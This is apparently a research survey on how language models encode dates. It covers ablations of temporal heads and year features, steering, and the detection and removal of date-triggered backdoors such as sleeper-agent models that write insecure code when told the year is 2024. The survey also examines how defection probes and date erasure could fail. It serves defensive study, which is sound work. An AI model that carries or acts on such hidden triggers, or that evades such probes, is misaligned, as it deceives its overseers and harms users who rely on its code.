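In all three models, scores on dated facts fell and the other scores barely changed, as one would hope from a date edit with few side effects. But the results behind these averages were very uneven. Phi-3-mini's large loss comes almost entirely from national defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Its average across the other six categories fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. Its circuits for defence budgets were also unusual, with only two or three nodes and a single edge even after the researchers lowered the threshold.

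In Llama 2, about half of the total drop in score comes from questions about the highest-grossing film of a year, where the score fell from 23.1% to 9.4%. The score for presidents fell from 80.7% to 75.6%, so the model still strongly preferred the right president. The scores for GDP and inflation were close to 10% before and after. Guessing among the eleven years would score about 9%, so these scores had almost no room to fall.

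Other heads may partly replace the ones that Park and colleagues disabled. In Llama 2, they found several more heads that appeared in only 70 to 80% of the dated circuits, and they called these backup temporal heads. In other research, a backup head is one that stays inactive until the main head fails and then takes over its function. Park and colleagues chose theirs by how often they appeared, so the name is a guess about what they do. Niwa and colleagues found that neither route compensates for the other, but heads could still replace one another within a route.

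Temporal heads also appeared, though more weakly, when the prompt implied the year ("In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens") instead of stating it ("In 2004"). This is relevant to inferred dates, but the model only had to recall the year of a famous past event, not work out the current year from the news.

Changing a head's output can improve an answer as well as worsen it. The researchers took a head's output from prompts where Llama 2 handled a year correctly and added it to a prompt where the model didn't. In one example, this changed the model's answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in 2009. Head 3 in layer 18 succeeded most often of all the heads they tried in that example, and one of the backup heads was also near the top.

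Not every model appears to have temporal heads. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, repeated the search with an updated version of the method. They found three temporal heads in Gemma 2 2B, all in layers 0 to 7, but none that stood out in Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

### Suppressing features for years

Govindan and colleagues concentrated on the MLPs instead. They used transcoders, which are networks that researchers train to imitate an MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

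$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list of features $f$ is much longer than $x$, but only a few features are active at a time, so each is easier to interpret than a neuron in the original MLP.

To find the features that matter, the team traced how each one affects later features and, eventually, the answer. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct effects, then

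$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the effects along paths of every length. They computed these effects for questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024, and kept the influential features at the tokens that spell out the year. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features appeared for every question and year, mostly in layers 4 to 7. Their descriptions include "numbers representing years" and "years starting with the number 20".

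About 40 other features appeared reliably for any one year. Some respond to events and people as well as to digits. One in layer 7 responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic, and several in layer 14 respond to names and events from a particular period. An eraser that targets only the digits of a year could miss information about the date carried by events and names.

The team then suppressed the 31 common features. They didn't set them to zero. If $n$ is a feature's activation, the new value is

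$$m(a + n), \quad \text{with } a = 1 \text{ and } m = -2$$

A feature with an activation of 3 becomes −8, and an inactive one becomes −2. They did this at every token except the last two and tested 100 questions that the model answered confidently. The questions came in a dated version ("In 2020, who won...") and an undated one ("Who recently won..."). The table gives F1 scores:

| Year | Dated question, no edit | 31 year features suppressed | 31 random features suppressed | Undated question, no edit |
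|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.736 | 0.514 |
| 2021 | 0.914 | 0.379 | 0.828 | 0.477 |
| 2022 | 0.917 | 0.302 | 0.813 | 0.425 |
| 2023 | 0.925 | 0.357 | 0.803 | 0.487 |
| 2024 | 0.903 | 0.493 | 0.779 | 0.549 |

For 2020, another table in the paper gives 0.324 instead of 0.381 for what looks like the same run. With either figure, suppressing the year features did far more damage than suppressing random ones. The damage was similar when the year came at the end of the question, with an F1 of 0.321 for 2020. A year placed after the name can't affect the model's representation of the name, so the damage doesn't depend on the subject-mediated route. The most likely reason is that these features lie upstream of both routes.

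The evidence is much weaker in the other two models. This table gives the F1 scores for 2020 and for two sets of timeless questions, one on common sense and one (GSM8K) of school mathematics problems:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated questions, no edit | 0.908 | 0.988 | 0.896 |
| Year features suppressed | 0.381 | 0.496 | 0.404 |
| Control features suppressed | 0.736 | 0.003 | 0.475 |
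| Common sense, before → after | 0.370 → 0.377 | 0.310 → 0.304 | 0.572 → 0.457 |
| School mathematics, before → after | 0.262 → 0.307 | 0.043 → 0.045 | 0.515 → 0.310 |

In Qwen3 4B, suppressing the control features did almost as much damage as suppressing the year features, and suppressing the year features also hurt the timeless tasks, so the model's loss on dated questions may be mostly general damage. In Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing the control features ruined the answers completely, so those features must have been doing something more basic than the year features and can't serve as a fair comparison. Llama's scores on timeless tasks held up when the year features were suppressed, but its mathematics score was already so low that it could hardly have fallen.

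The difference may arise partly because the transcoders imitate some models better than others. Gemma scored 0.73, Llama 0.60 and Qwen 0.46 on a measure of how much of the model's computation the transcoder features account for. A feature labelled "year" may therefore correspond less closely to anything Qwen itself uses.

The team also tested the models on Taqa, an independent set of questions whose answers change over time. Gemma's F1 for 2020 fell from 0.207 to 0.157, a smaller loss from a much lower starting point. The paper lists identical Taqa scores for Qwen, which is probably a copying error, so only the Gemma figures are safe to use.

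### Why answers became wrong instead of undated

Suppressing the temporal components lowered the model's F1 on questions like "In 2020, who won..." to 0.381, below the 0.514 for 2020 on the undated version, "Who recently won...". If suppression had simply removed the year from the question, the two scores should have matched.

Govindan and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two answers. The edit made both less probable, but the answer for 2020 lost more (0.151) than the recent answer did (0.064). As a result, the answer for 2020 went from 0.052 ahead to 0.035 behind. The same happened for every year from 2021 to 2024. Because the recent answer moved ahead without becoming more probable, this reversal doesn't show a return to the undated answer. Much of the lost probability went to other answers, including ones that were correct in other years.

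Part of the explanation is that the edited prompt still begins with "In 2020", and the model still has features, heads and later layers that respond to the presence of a date. Suppression makes the year harder to identify, but it doesn't make the model treat the prompt as undated. The model might then reasonably spread its probability over winners from several years.

The negative values probably make this worse. A transcoder feature is normally zero or higher, so setting it to −8 pushes the activations in a direction that no prompt would produce. Later layers may then treat the result as a different year or as noise instead of as a missing year.

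General damage also explains some of the loss. Suppressing random features caused between a sixth and a third as much loss as suppressing the year features, depending on the year.

Suppressing other influential features, from layer 12 upwards, came closer to producing undated answers. F1 was between 0.442 and 0.682, near the undated scores. For 2020, the score for the recent answer fell by only 0.015, while the score for the dated answer fell by 0.095. The model may already have retrieved the candidate answers by that stage, so removing the year there would leave it to pick one by default. But these features are tied to particular periods, so an eraser built this way would need to cover every year a trigger might use, including years with no events in the model's training data.

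Suppressing only the five common features that contributed most did less harm than the full edit, mainly because it removed less of the year's influence. It left an F1 of 0.562 for 2020, with the dated and recent answers about equally probable. Across the five years, it caused roughly half to two thirds of the full edit's loss in F1 and a similar share of its shift away from the dated answer.

### Replacing the year

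The same team had earlier tried to steer models to answer for a chosen year, instead of disabling the model's own sense of the year. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) ran a short phrase such as "2022" through the model, saved the residual stream at a given layer, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added the result at the same layer to the beginning of a question. Some versions also subtracted the vector for "recent", and others repeated the addition over several layers.

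When Llama 2 7B was asked for the current prime minister of Japan, its top answer was normally Yoshihide Suga, who held the office in 2020 and 2021. With the vector for 2022, its top answer was Fumio Kishida, the correct answer for that year. On questions that Llama 2 7B could answer confidently, the method raised F1 by up to 10 points compared with asking about the present, and by up to 5 points compared with naming the year in the prompt. On the full question set, it scored within about one point of fine-tuning the model for that year, although creating a vector took 0.05 seconds and fine-tuning took at least ten minutes.

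To check for side effects, the team also scored each answer against the correct answers for all the years in the dataset and kept the score for the best match. This score should have dropped sharply if steering had destroyed the facts, but it stayed close to its level without steering. The model was therefore mostly replacing the correct answer for one year with the correct answer for another.

This seems to conflict with Niwa and colleagues' finding that a general year offset has little effect, because the vector for "2022" is also the same for every question. The results probably differ because the vectors were inserted in different places. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* attributes the effect to changes in the lower layers. A year added near the start of the prompt and early in the network can still combine with the name, so the model can work out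 the answer for Japan in 2022. Niwa and colleagues inserted their offset directly into the name's vector and blocked later tokens from attending to the year.

Replacing a date early in the network may therefore do less harm than suppressing it later. The model would still answer coherently, but for the wrong year whenever the real date mattered. The method doesn't work reliably with every kind of vector, though. When Govindan and colleagues amplified the year-specific features in their later study, F1 on undated questions for 2020 rose only from 0.071 to 0.177, a little over a third of the way to the 0.351 that the model scored when the question named the year. The scores are so low because these questions come from a harder selection than the ones in the suppression test.

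### Why the losses differ so much

Zeroing the temporal heads lowered scores on dated facts by about 14% in Llama 2, 12% in Qwen1.5 and 27% in Phi-3-mini. Suppressing the year features lowered Gemma 2 2B's score for 2020 by 58%. The experiments differ in several ways besides the type of component disabled, so the larger drop in Gemma doesn't show that years depend more on MLPs than on attention heads.

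The edits differed in strength. Park and colleagues zeroed one or two heads out of the 1,024 in Llama 2. Govindan and colleagues changed 31 features at nearly every token and pushed them well below zero. Even their random edit lowered Gemma's score for 2020 by 19%, a larger drop than Llama 2's when its temporal heads were off.

The components also act at different points between the year and the answer. The common features help build the representation of the year, so disabling them damages the input to every later component that uses the year. A temporal head only carries the year from one place to another. If it is disabled, other heads can still carry the year along either route.

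The studies also used different questions and scores. Govindan and colleagues chose questions that the model answered confidently, so scores had a lot of room to fall. Park and colleagues included categories in which their models were barely better than chance. Park and colleagues' score also reflects small shifts in probability, while F1 changes only when the model writes a different answer.

Selecting questions that a model answers well also makes it look more reliable about dates than it usually is. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Khodja, Bechet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 unedited models could tell the right dates for a fact from the wrong ones. The best model did so perfectly for only 11% of the facts. An erasure experiment should therefore compare each answer with the same model's answer before the edit, because many answers would have been wrong anyway.

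### Uses of the date that these studies did not test

The ablation studies used questions about who held an office, which team someone played for or who won a prize. A person who states the current date often wants to know something else, such as whether a deadline has passed, how old someone is, what the date will be in eight months, or whether the model's information is out of date. The results for dated facts may not apply to these tasks, because the tasks use the date differently.

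Checking a deadline or calculating an age requires comparing two dates. Suppose a prompt says that today is 4 May 2031 and that an invoice was due on 30 June 2030. If an edit makes both years the same, the dates differ only in day and month, and the invoice appears not to be due yet. If it changes only the current year, to 2020 for example, payment appears to be due in ten years. Similarly, a person born on 1 January 2020 is 11 on 4 May 2031, but would seem to be 0 if an edit made the two years equal, or 4 if it changed only the current year to 2024.

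It matters whether an edit affects every year in the prompt or only the current one. Govindan and colleagues suppressed the year features at nearly every token, and a similar edit would also damage a birth date or due date in the prompt. In OLMo2-7B, the tense direction that van Adrichem and colleagues found also responds to numbers in sums, so removing it might make the model worse at subtraction as well as at judging what is in the past.

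Date arithmetic depends on the year less often. Eight months after 4 October 2031 is 4 June 2032, and a model could get the month right but fail to move on to the next year. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* treats this kind of reasoning as a separate problem from recalling facts for a given year. Bhatia and colleagues found a correlation between a readable year and accurate answers about dates, but it doesn't show how much arithmetic would suffer without the year. The school mathematics scores above don't show this either, because that test wasn't designed to measure reasoning about dates.

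A wrong date can also do more harm in a long task than in a single answer. In *M-TRACE*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe "time-anchor drift", in which a model adopts a wrong time reference early in a chain of reasoning and keeps it to the end. They attribute this to conflicts between what the model learned and what it retrieves, not to ablation, but an edit that leaves the model with a wrong year could have the same effect. For example, an assistant planning a project might work out every deadline from the wrong year, and a test made up of one-line questions would not detect the error.

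Disabling temporal components may do the most harm to a model's ability to recognise that its knowledge is stale. A model whose data ends in 2023 should be cautious about naming the current champion in 2031, and should search for the answer if it can. Both require it to notice the gap between its cutoff and the current date. If an edit makes every prompt look as if it came from the training period, the model may present an eight-year-old answer as current.

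Unedited models already handle questions that depend on the current date poorly. Van Adrichem and colleagues' base models, for example, usually gave an outdated answer when asked for the latest example of something. A test of dated facts can't show whether erasure makes this worse, because it only measures answers the model has already learned. The right response to a question about 2031 may be to decline, give a warning or search, and a test would have to accept all of these.

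### What small and older models can show

All the ablation and knockout results come from models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Only the steering experiments included a larger one, Llama 2 70B. Niwa and colleagues explain that smaller models know too few facts that change over time, and that larger ones take a lot of computation to study because each example requires about 150 times as much as an ordinary prediction.

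It's unclear how model size would affect the results. Govindan and colleagues expect larger models to have more specialised features for time, which would make it easier to remove the date without damaging anything else. But a larger model also has room for more copies of the same information, so disabling a few components might do almost nothing. The models tested so far show no clear trend, and even Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are similar in size, gave different results.

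Some of the tools also work better on older models. The method Park and colleagues used to find temporal heads didn't support grouped-query attention, a design used in Llama 3 in which several heads share keys and values. They still found two candidate heads in Llama 3 8B, but with less detailed circuits.

The tests also required short answers, mostly names. Many current models write out their reasoning first and can search the web, so they might state the year several times before answering. Each mention could restore an erased date or spread a wrong one, and measuring a single next word or a short answer can't show which happens.

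## Does a date-triggered model act on the date itself?

The clearest evidence from inside a date-triggered model suggests that it acts on both the date and the task. In April 2024, Anthropic reported results from its defection probes, which flag prompts that are about to set off the conditional behaviour. The probes detected a strong signal when the question was of the kind the behaviour applied to, but almost none for other questions, even when the prompt gave the same triggering year.

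### A probe fitted on one question

The main model in the study was comparable to Claude 2. It wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave 2024. It responded normally to questions that weren't about code, whichever year the prompt gave.

Anthropic's simplest probe needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the model, saved the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

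$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = v^\top h(x)$$

The score $s(x)$ of a new prompt $x$ is the projection of its last activation onto $v$. Neither text mentions a year or code, so the probe contains no information about the trigger or the behaviour. The score is also computed before the model writes anything, so it can't reflect flaws in the finished code.

The test prompts were ordinary questions and coding questions, each with both years. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those the model had seen in training. Anthropic scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that triggers the behaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The probe scored 99.3%, and guessing would score 50%. That is the lower of two scores, one counting false alarms on coding questions and the other on ordinary questions.

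Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%, and so did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on every other model organism Anthropic tried, including some that insulted the user whenever the trigger was present.

### How prominent the signal is

The same method found nothing in the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. The signal therefore came from the backdoor training, not simply from coding questions or the number 2024.

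Other controls made it less clear what the probe measures. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from obvious factual questions unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7%. An assistant that denies being helpful is also saying something false, so the direction may have as much to do with falsehood as with harm, and the probe's success doesn't show that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous.

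Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor probes, but the best reached 95.3%. Its success gives a rough idea of the size of the signal. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the average activations of the prompts that set off the behaviour and those that don't, and let $S$ be the typical distance of an activation from its own group's average. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks both by about the same factor, so the number of dimensions cancels out. If the activations are roughly bell-shaped and vary in many directions, then

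$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{z\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,S}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$, a draw from a standard normal distribution, measures how well the direction happens to line up with the signal. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2. For that draw to give 95.3%, $\Delta/S$ must be about 0.7. With groups of equal size, a single yes-or-no property would then account for more than a tenth of all the variation between prompts, even though the prompts also differ in subject, length and wording.

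The 99.3% is less impressive because the signal is so large that any direction overlapping with it moderately will make a good probe. But with the question about helpfulness, the researchers knew in advance which end of the scale indicated the behaviour, whereas they could identify the best random direction only by testing it on prompts that set off the behaviour.

### Date and task together

Anthropic's most important finding for date triggers doesn't depend on the probe. At each layer, the researchers measured how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 were, relative to the variation within each year. They did this separately for the two kinds of question:

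| Part of the network | Coding questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | years close together | years close together |
| Middle layers | years far apart | years close together |
| Late layers | gap gradually shrinks | years close together |

The researchers also computed the first principal component of the coding questions' activations, the direction along which those activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction cleanly separated 2023 from 2024 for the coding questions but hardly separated the years for the other questions.

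A signal for the date alone would move the activation by the same amount whatever the question, and a signal for the task alone wouldn't respond to the year at all. To test for a combination, one can compare the effect of the year on the average activation $\bar h$ in the two kinds of question:

$$\left(\bar h_{\text{code},\,2024} - \bar h_{\text{code},\,2023}\right) - \left(\bar h_{\text{other},\,2024} - \bar h_{\text{other},\,2023}\right)$$

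This difference would be zero if the model only added a date signal to a task signal. In the middle layers of Anthropic's model, it is evidently large, so the prominent signal behaves like the trigger feature $T(D, Q)$ in the causal hypothesis. Anthropic likewise concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, not just which year it has read.

The date may still be present for the other questions. All the measurements come from the last token, and the model could keep the year at the position where the prompt states it. A probe fitted to find a gap can also read it easily even when the gap is small compared with other variation. The result shows only that the date isn't prominent at the last token, not that the model has discarded it.

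The model organisms that insult the user can't help separate the date from the trigger feature. In late years they insult the user whatever the question, so a late year and an imminent insult always occur together, and a probe for either would score well.

It's also unclear whether the model responds to the idea of a late date or just to the token "2024", because the prompts contain only two years. If it responds to the token, it might not need a general representation of years.

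The study read activations but didn't ablate any, so it doesn't show that the feature causes the insecure code or that the feature would stop activating if the date were removed. The feature's activation could even be an early stage of the answer, such as a plan to write a particular kind of code.

### The same probes on newer models

Defection probes work much less well on other model organisms. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt them from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on backdoors in six newer models. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and its trigger, in the paper's illustration, is a line giving the current year as 2024. The others included refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. These are the AUROC scores,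 with 0.5 as chance:

| Model | Probe, year-triggered compliance | Probe, average of all behaviours | Best single feature, year-triggered compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.636 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.798 | 0.625 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.826 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.708 | 0.566 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.841 | 0.604 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.541 | 0.396 | 0.838 |

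The probe did better on the year-triggered behaviour than on average, but it never came close to 99%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was barely better than guessing, although a single feature from a learned dictionary separated the same prompts fairly well. So the information was present in the model, but the yes-or-no questions didn't point to it. The last column somewhat overstates how well the features do, because it reports only the best one.

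Some of the low averages mask a reversed signal. When a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, the probe scored 0.256. Reversing it would give 0.744, but nobody would know to do that without examples of the triggered behaviour. This undermines the probe's main advantage in Anthropic's models.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. In the newer one, Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models, different behaviours and different training. Their prompts without the trigger had no year, while Anthropic's had 2023 in place of 2024, so a feature that merely responds to the presence of a date line could score well in the newer study. They also didn't vary the task, so we can't tell from their scores whether their models combine the date with the question, as Anthropic's models did.

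### Changing the trigger feature

Mahmoud and colleagues did go beyond reading activations. They looked for dictionary features whose activity differed most between a backdoored model and the original when both read the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3 8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three behaviours they used in the search. They then steered against each feature on prompts with the trigger, and towards it on prompts without. For the year-triggered compliance, the results were:

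| Feature | Reduction when suppressed (%) | Behaviour without the trigger when amplified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 98 | 58 |
| 25828 | 89 | 2 |
| 33881 | 98 | 44 |
| 40485 | 16 | 68 |
| 59906 | 56 | 72 |

The features that control this behaviour probably don't represent the date, because they also affect behaviours triggered by other cues. For example, suppressing feature 25828 reduced country-triggered unsafe advice by 81%. This fits a causal chain in which the date or another cue feeds into something more general, which produces the behaviour.

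The features might merely govern how willing the model is to comply. Suppressing them would then make it refuse harmful requests, whatever had prompted it to accept them. That doesn't fit feature 25828 well, since suppressing it also eliminated refusals in the model trained to refuse harmless requests. Suppression could also have reduced both behaviours by garbling the output, and the table of results includes no random features for comparison. But garbling makes it harder to explain the prompts where amplifying a feature produced the behaviour.

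Steering along the defection probe's own direction made the model give the unsafe country advice on 99% of prompts without the trigger. Steering the opposite way on prompts with the trigger reduced that advice by only 38%. A direction can evidently be enough to cause a behaviour even when the model can also produce it in other ways.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour, but acknowledge that their exact role is unclear. The switch doesn't appear in every date-triggered model. In one model, the year 2027 triggered a bias towards a particular country, but the shared features neither responded strongly nor controlled the bias. Only two features consistently did both, and they were specific to that country and its language. A date may therefore lead fairly directly to some kinds of content, without a general signal that the model is about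 to misbehave.

### Where a cue becomes a decision

Studies of the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French after a Latin phrase, show in more detail how a cue leads to a decision. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* places this in layers 3 to 7 of the 8B model's 32 layers. Many attention heads carry pieces of the phrase to the last token of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%.

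From then on, the decision depended on that one position. Corrupting it at any layer stopped the switch to French, while by layer 28 corrupting the other trigger tokens made little difference. The final MLP supplied about 62% of the effect on the output. If a date trigger works the same way, the tokens that spell out the year matter only early on, and editing them at later layers would not change the decision.

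The exact layer is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers located it by disrupting the trigger and then restoring the activation at the last token, one layer at a time. Restoring layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they had disrupted the trigger with random noise, but 47% when they had replaced it with common English words.

The signal in Anthropic's model became prominent later, at around 45% of the model's depth, possibly because the Latin phrase is a sufficient trigger by itself, whereas Anthropic's model also had to detect that the question was about code. But the models differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the signal may have appeared before it became prominent.

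Layer depth explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two Gaperon papers about whether the backdoor uses the model's normal language mechanisms. In the 8B model, the heads that most clearly serve both the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, near the output. The signal can therefore bypass the ordinary representation of language in the middle layers and still rejoin it in the late ones.

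A probe for upcoming behaviour can also fail completely, as when the language probes missed Gaperon-8B's switch to French. Anthropic's probes may have worked because its models happened to represent the upcoming behaviour in a form that a probe based on a yes-or-no question could detect.

### Whether training created the signal

Anthropic suspects that the backdoor training made the signal so prominent. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that simple probes may work on these models because the models are too simplistic.

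There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 model organisms with the same models before fine-tuning. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text revealed what the fine-tuning was about. An AI agent with this evidence was more than twice as good as agents that could only question the model at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace but sometimes also weakened the trained behaviour.

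None of those 33 models had a date trigger. The trace is also a constant shift that appears whatever the model reads, so it would be the same for 2023 and 2024 and would cancel out in a comparison of the two years. The paper makes the general worry more credible, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's signal, which appears only for late dates and coding questions.

The training method also affects how easily researchers can find a behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 model organisms with seven training techniques. The ease of identifying the behaviour varied widely, even after they allowed for how strongly each model showed it. Two techniques often made it harder to find, including a more realistic one that mixed the behaviour into the model's normal post-training. This fits the possibility that Anthropic's probes had an unusually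 easy target.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from that project with the logit lens, a tool that converts intermediate activations directly into likely next words. It recovered the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and ordinary conversational quality (0.61). This suggests that crude training can hide a behaviour from some tools by damaging the model, while making it more obvious to others. The evidence is at most suggestive, because it consists only of correlations across 19 small models, and neither study tested defection probes or date triggers.

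The worry about artefacts applies more to how prominent the trigger feature is than to whether it exists. A model whose behaviour depends on both the date and the task has to combine them somewhere, however it learned to. But it doesn't have to do so by the middle of the network, or along a direction so dominant that one random guess in a thousand nearly finds it. A model that developed a date trigger without anyone planting it might combine the two only near the output, or spread the result over many weak directions. The date could then be easier to find than the decision that depends on it.

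## Would erasing the date remove the triggered behaviour?

Erasing the date should stop a behaviour from depending on the date, as long as the trigger feature gets its date information only through the activations that the edit changes. The behaviour may stay on, depending on the value that replaces the real date. Disabling the trigger feature itself is more direct and has almost completely removed backdoors triggered by other cues, but finding the right feature usually requires examples of the triggered behaviour, which a defender may not have.

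### Why erasure should work

In the causal hypothesis, a complete erasure leaves the trigger feature $T(D, Q)$ depending only on $Q$, the rest of the prompt. For any two dates $t$ and $t'$, then,

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid t, Q) = P(\text{behaviour} \mid t', Q)$$

The later layers can't use information that doesn't reach them, however complicated they are. A defender who erases the date therefore doesn't need to know what the triggered behaviour is or what year it starts.

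The argument fails if usable date information survives the edit in any of the ways described earlier, or if $Q$ contains clues to the date, such as the name of a new product.

There is some reason to expect a date trigger to use the model's ordinary representation of dates, because training adjusts existing weights and could reuse a direction that already separates years. The Gaperon models, which switch language after a Latin phrase, reuse existing attention heads. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the ten heads most important to a trigger with the ten most important to ordinary text in the same language. Three to six were the same, depending on the model and language, when chance would give almost none. But that overlap concerns how the models produce French or German, not how they detect the phrase. The models had no established representation of the phrase for a backdoor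 to use, as they do for years.

### A toy switch

A made-up switch shows why removing the dependence on the date isn't enough. Let $d$ be 0 for an early date and 1 for a late one, and suppose the behaviour appears with probability

$$\sigma(8(d - 0.5)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real model.

| Edit | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
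| None | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Reset $d$ to 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Reset $d$ to 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Reset $d$ to 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% |

All three edits erase the date completely, but only the first makes the model safe. Resetting $d$ to 0.5 makes the model misbehave half the time, including on early dates, where it used to behave well.

An eraser such as LEACE resets the date to its average over the prompts used to fit the eraser, so how often the triggered behaviour appears depends on those prompts. If a tenth of them have late dates, the average is 0.1 and the behaviour appears 3.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% if nine tenths have late dates.

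If a model misbehaves whatever the date, ordinary tests will at least reveal the fault. A tester could deliberately set $d$ to 1 to expose a hidden behaviour before anyone relies on the model.

Steering can make the toy model safe without erasing anything. Subtracting 1 from $d$ in every prompt gives late dates a value of 0, so the behaviour appears 1.8% of the time, and early dates a value of −1, so it almost never appears. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a similar method for real backdoors, in which a single vector built from the most important attention heads strengthens the behaviour when added and weakens it when subtracted. However, a strong enough cue can overcome a fixed shift. In the toy model, a prompt that pushed $d$ to 2 would trigger the behaviour 98.2% of the time even with the shift.

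### A second route for the date

Suppose the date also reaches the switch through a second signal, $e$, which the defender doesn't know about. Like $d$, it is 0 for early dates and 1 for late ones, and the probability is $\sigma(4d + 4e - 4)$.

| Edit | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Reset $d$ to 0.5 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Reset $d$ to 0 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Reset both to 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

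The two signals have equal weight, so resetting $d$ to 0.5 removes half of the date's influence on the input to $\sigma$. Yet the gap between late and early dates only shrinks from 96 percentage points to 76, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at both ends and a large change in the input there has a small effect on the output. In a real experiment, a small drop in the behaviour wouldn't show that the erased representation was unimportant.

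The edit can also have no visible effect. If either signal is enough on its own to trigger the behaviour, as with $\sigma(8d + 8e - 4)$, then after $d$ is reset to 0 the behaviour still occurs 1.8% of the time for early dates and 98.2% for late ones. A second signal is plausible because dated facts reach a model's answer by two routes, and some attention heads may act as backups for others.

### How the cue changes the problem

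A trigger may respond to the characters "2024" rather than to their meaning. In that case, the edit must hide which year the prompt names as well as whether it falls before or after the cutoff. An eraser fitted with only those two categories could leave 2024 distinguishable from 2023 and 2025, so each year needs its own category. The edit must also reach the year's tokens before attention heads copy information from them. A defender who controls the prompt could more simply replace the year in the text.

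In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor activated by the phrase "Current year: 2024". They disabled one attention head at a time by making it attend equally to every token available to it, so it could no longer pick out the relevant ones. In the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, this reduced its success rate by an average of 40%. The reduction was similar across heads (39.8 to 43.2%), so the effect doesn't seem to come from one specialised date head. The trigger was a single fixed phrase, so the model may have been responding to the whole phrase instead of the year.

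When Lin and colleagues trained two more backdoors into the model, disabling a single head reduced the original trigger's success by about 94%. The most important layers also moved from around layer 18 to around layer 4. A date erasure fitted to one version of a model could therefore miss the trigger after further training.

If the trigger responds to a date that the model infers from events, removing the digits of a year won't disable it. The edit must either erase the inferred date where the model stores it or remove date information from the names, events and punctuation before the model combines them. The defender should fit the eraser on prompts that imply their dates as well as prompts that state them, because the model may represent the two differently. Small models may be unable to support such a trigger, since the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested did not reliably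 place events in time.

A trigger could also respond to unfamiliar events without estimating a date. If a model's training data ends in 2024, it won't include the name of the winner of a 2031 election, and an unfamiliar name in a news report could be enough to set off the trigger. An eraser fitted on stated years would leave this trigger intact, but one fitted on real headlines from before and after the cutoff might remove it, because the later headlines are also the unfamiliar ones and the eraser wouldn't separate unfamiliarity from date. This might also make the model worse at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

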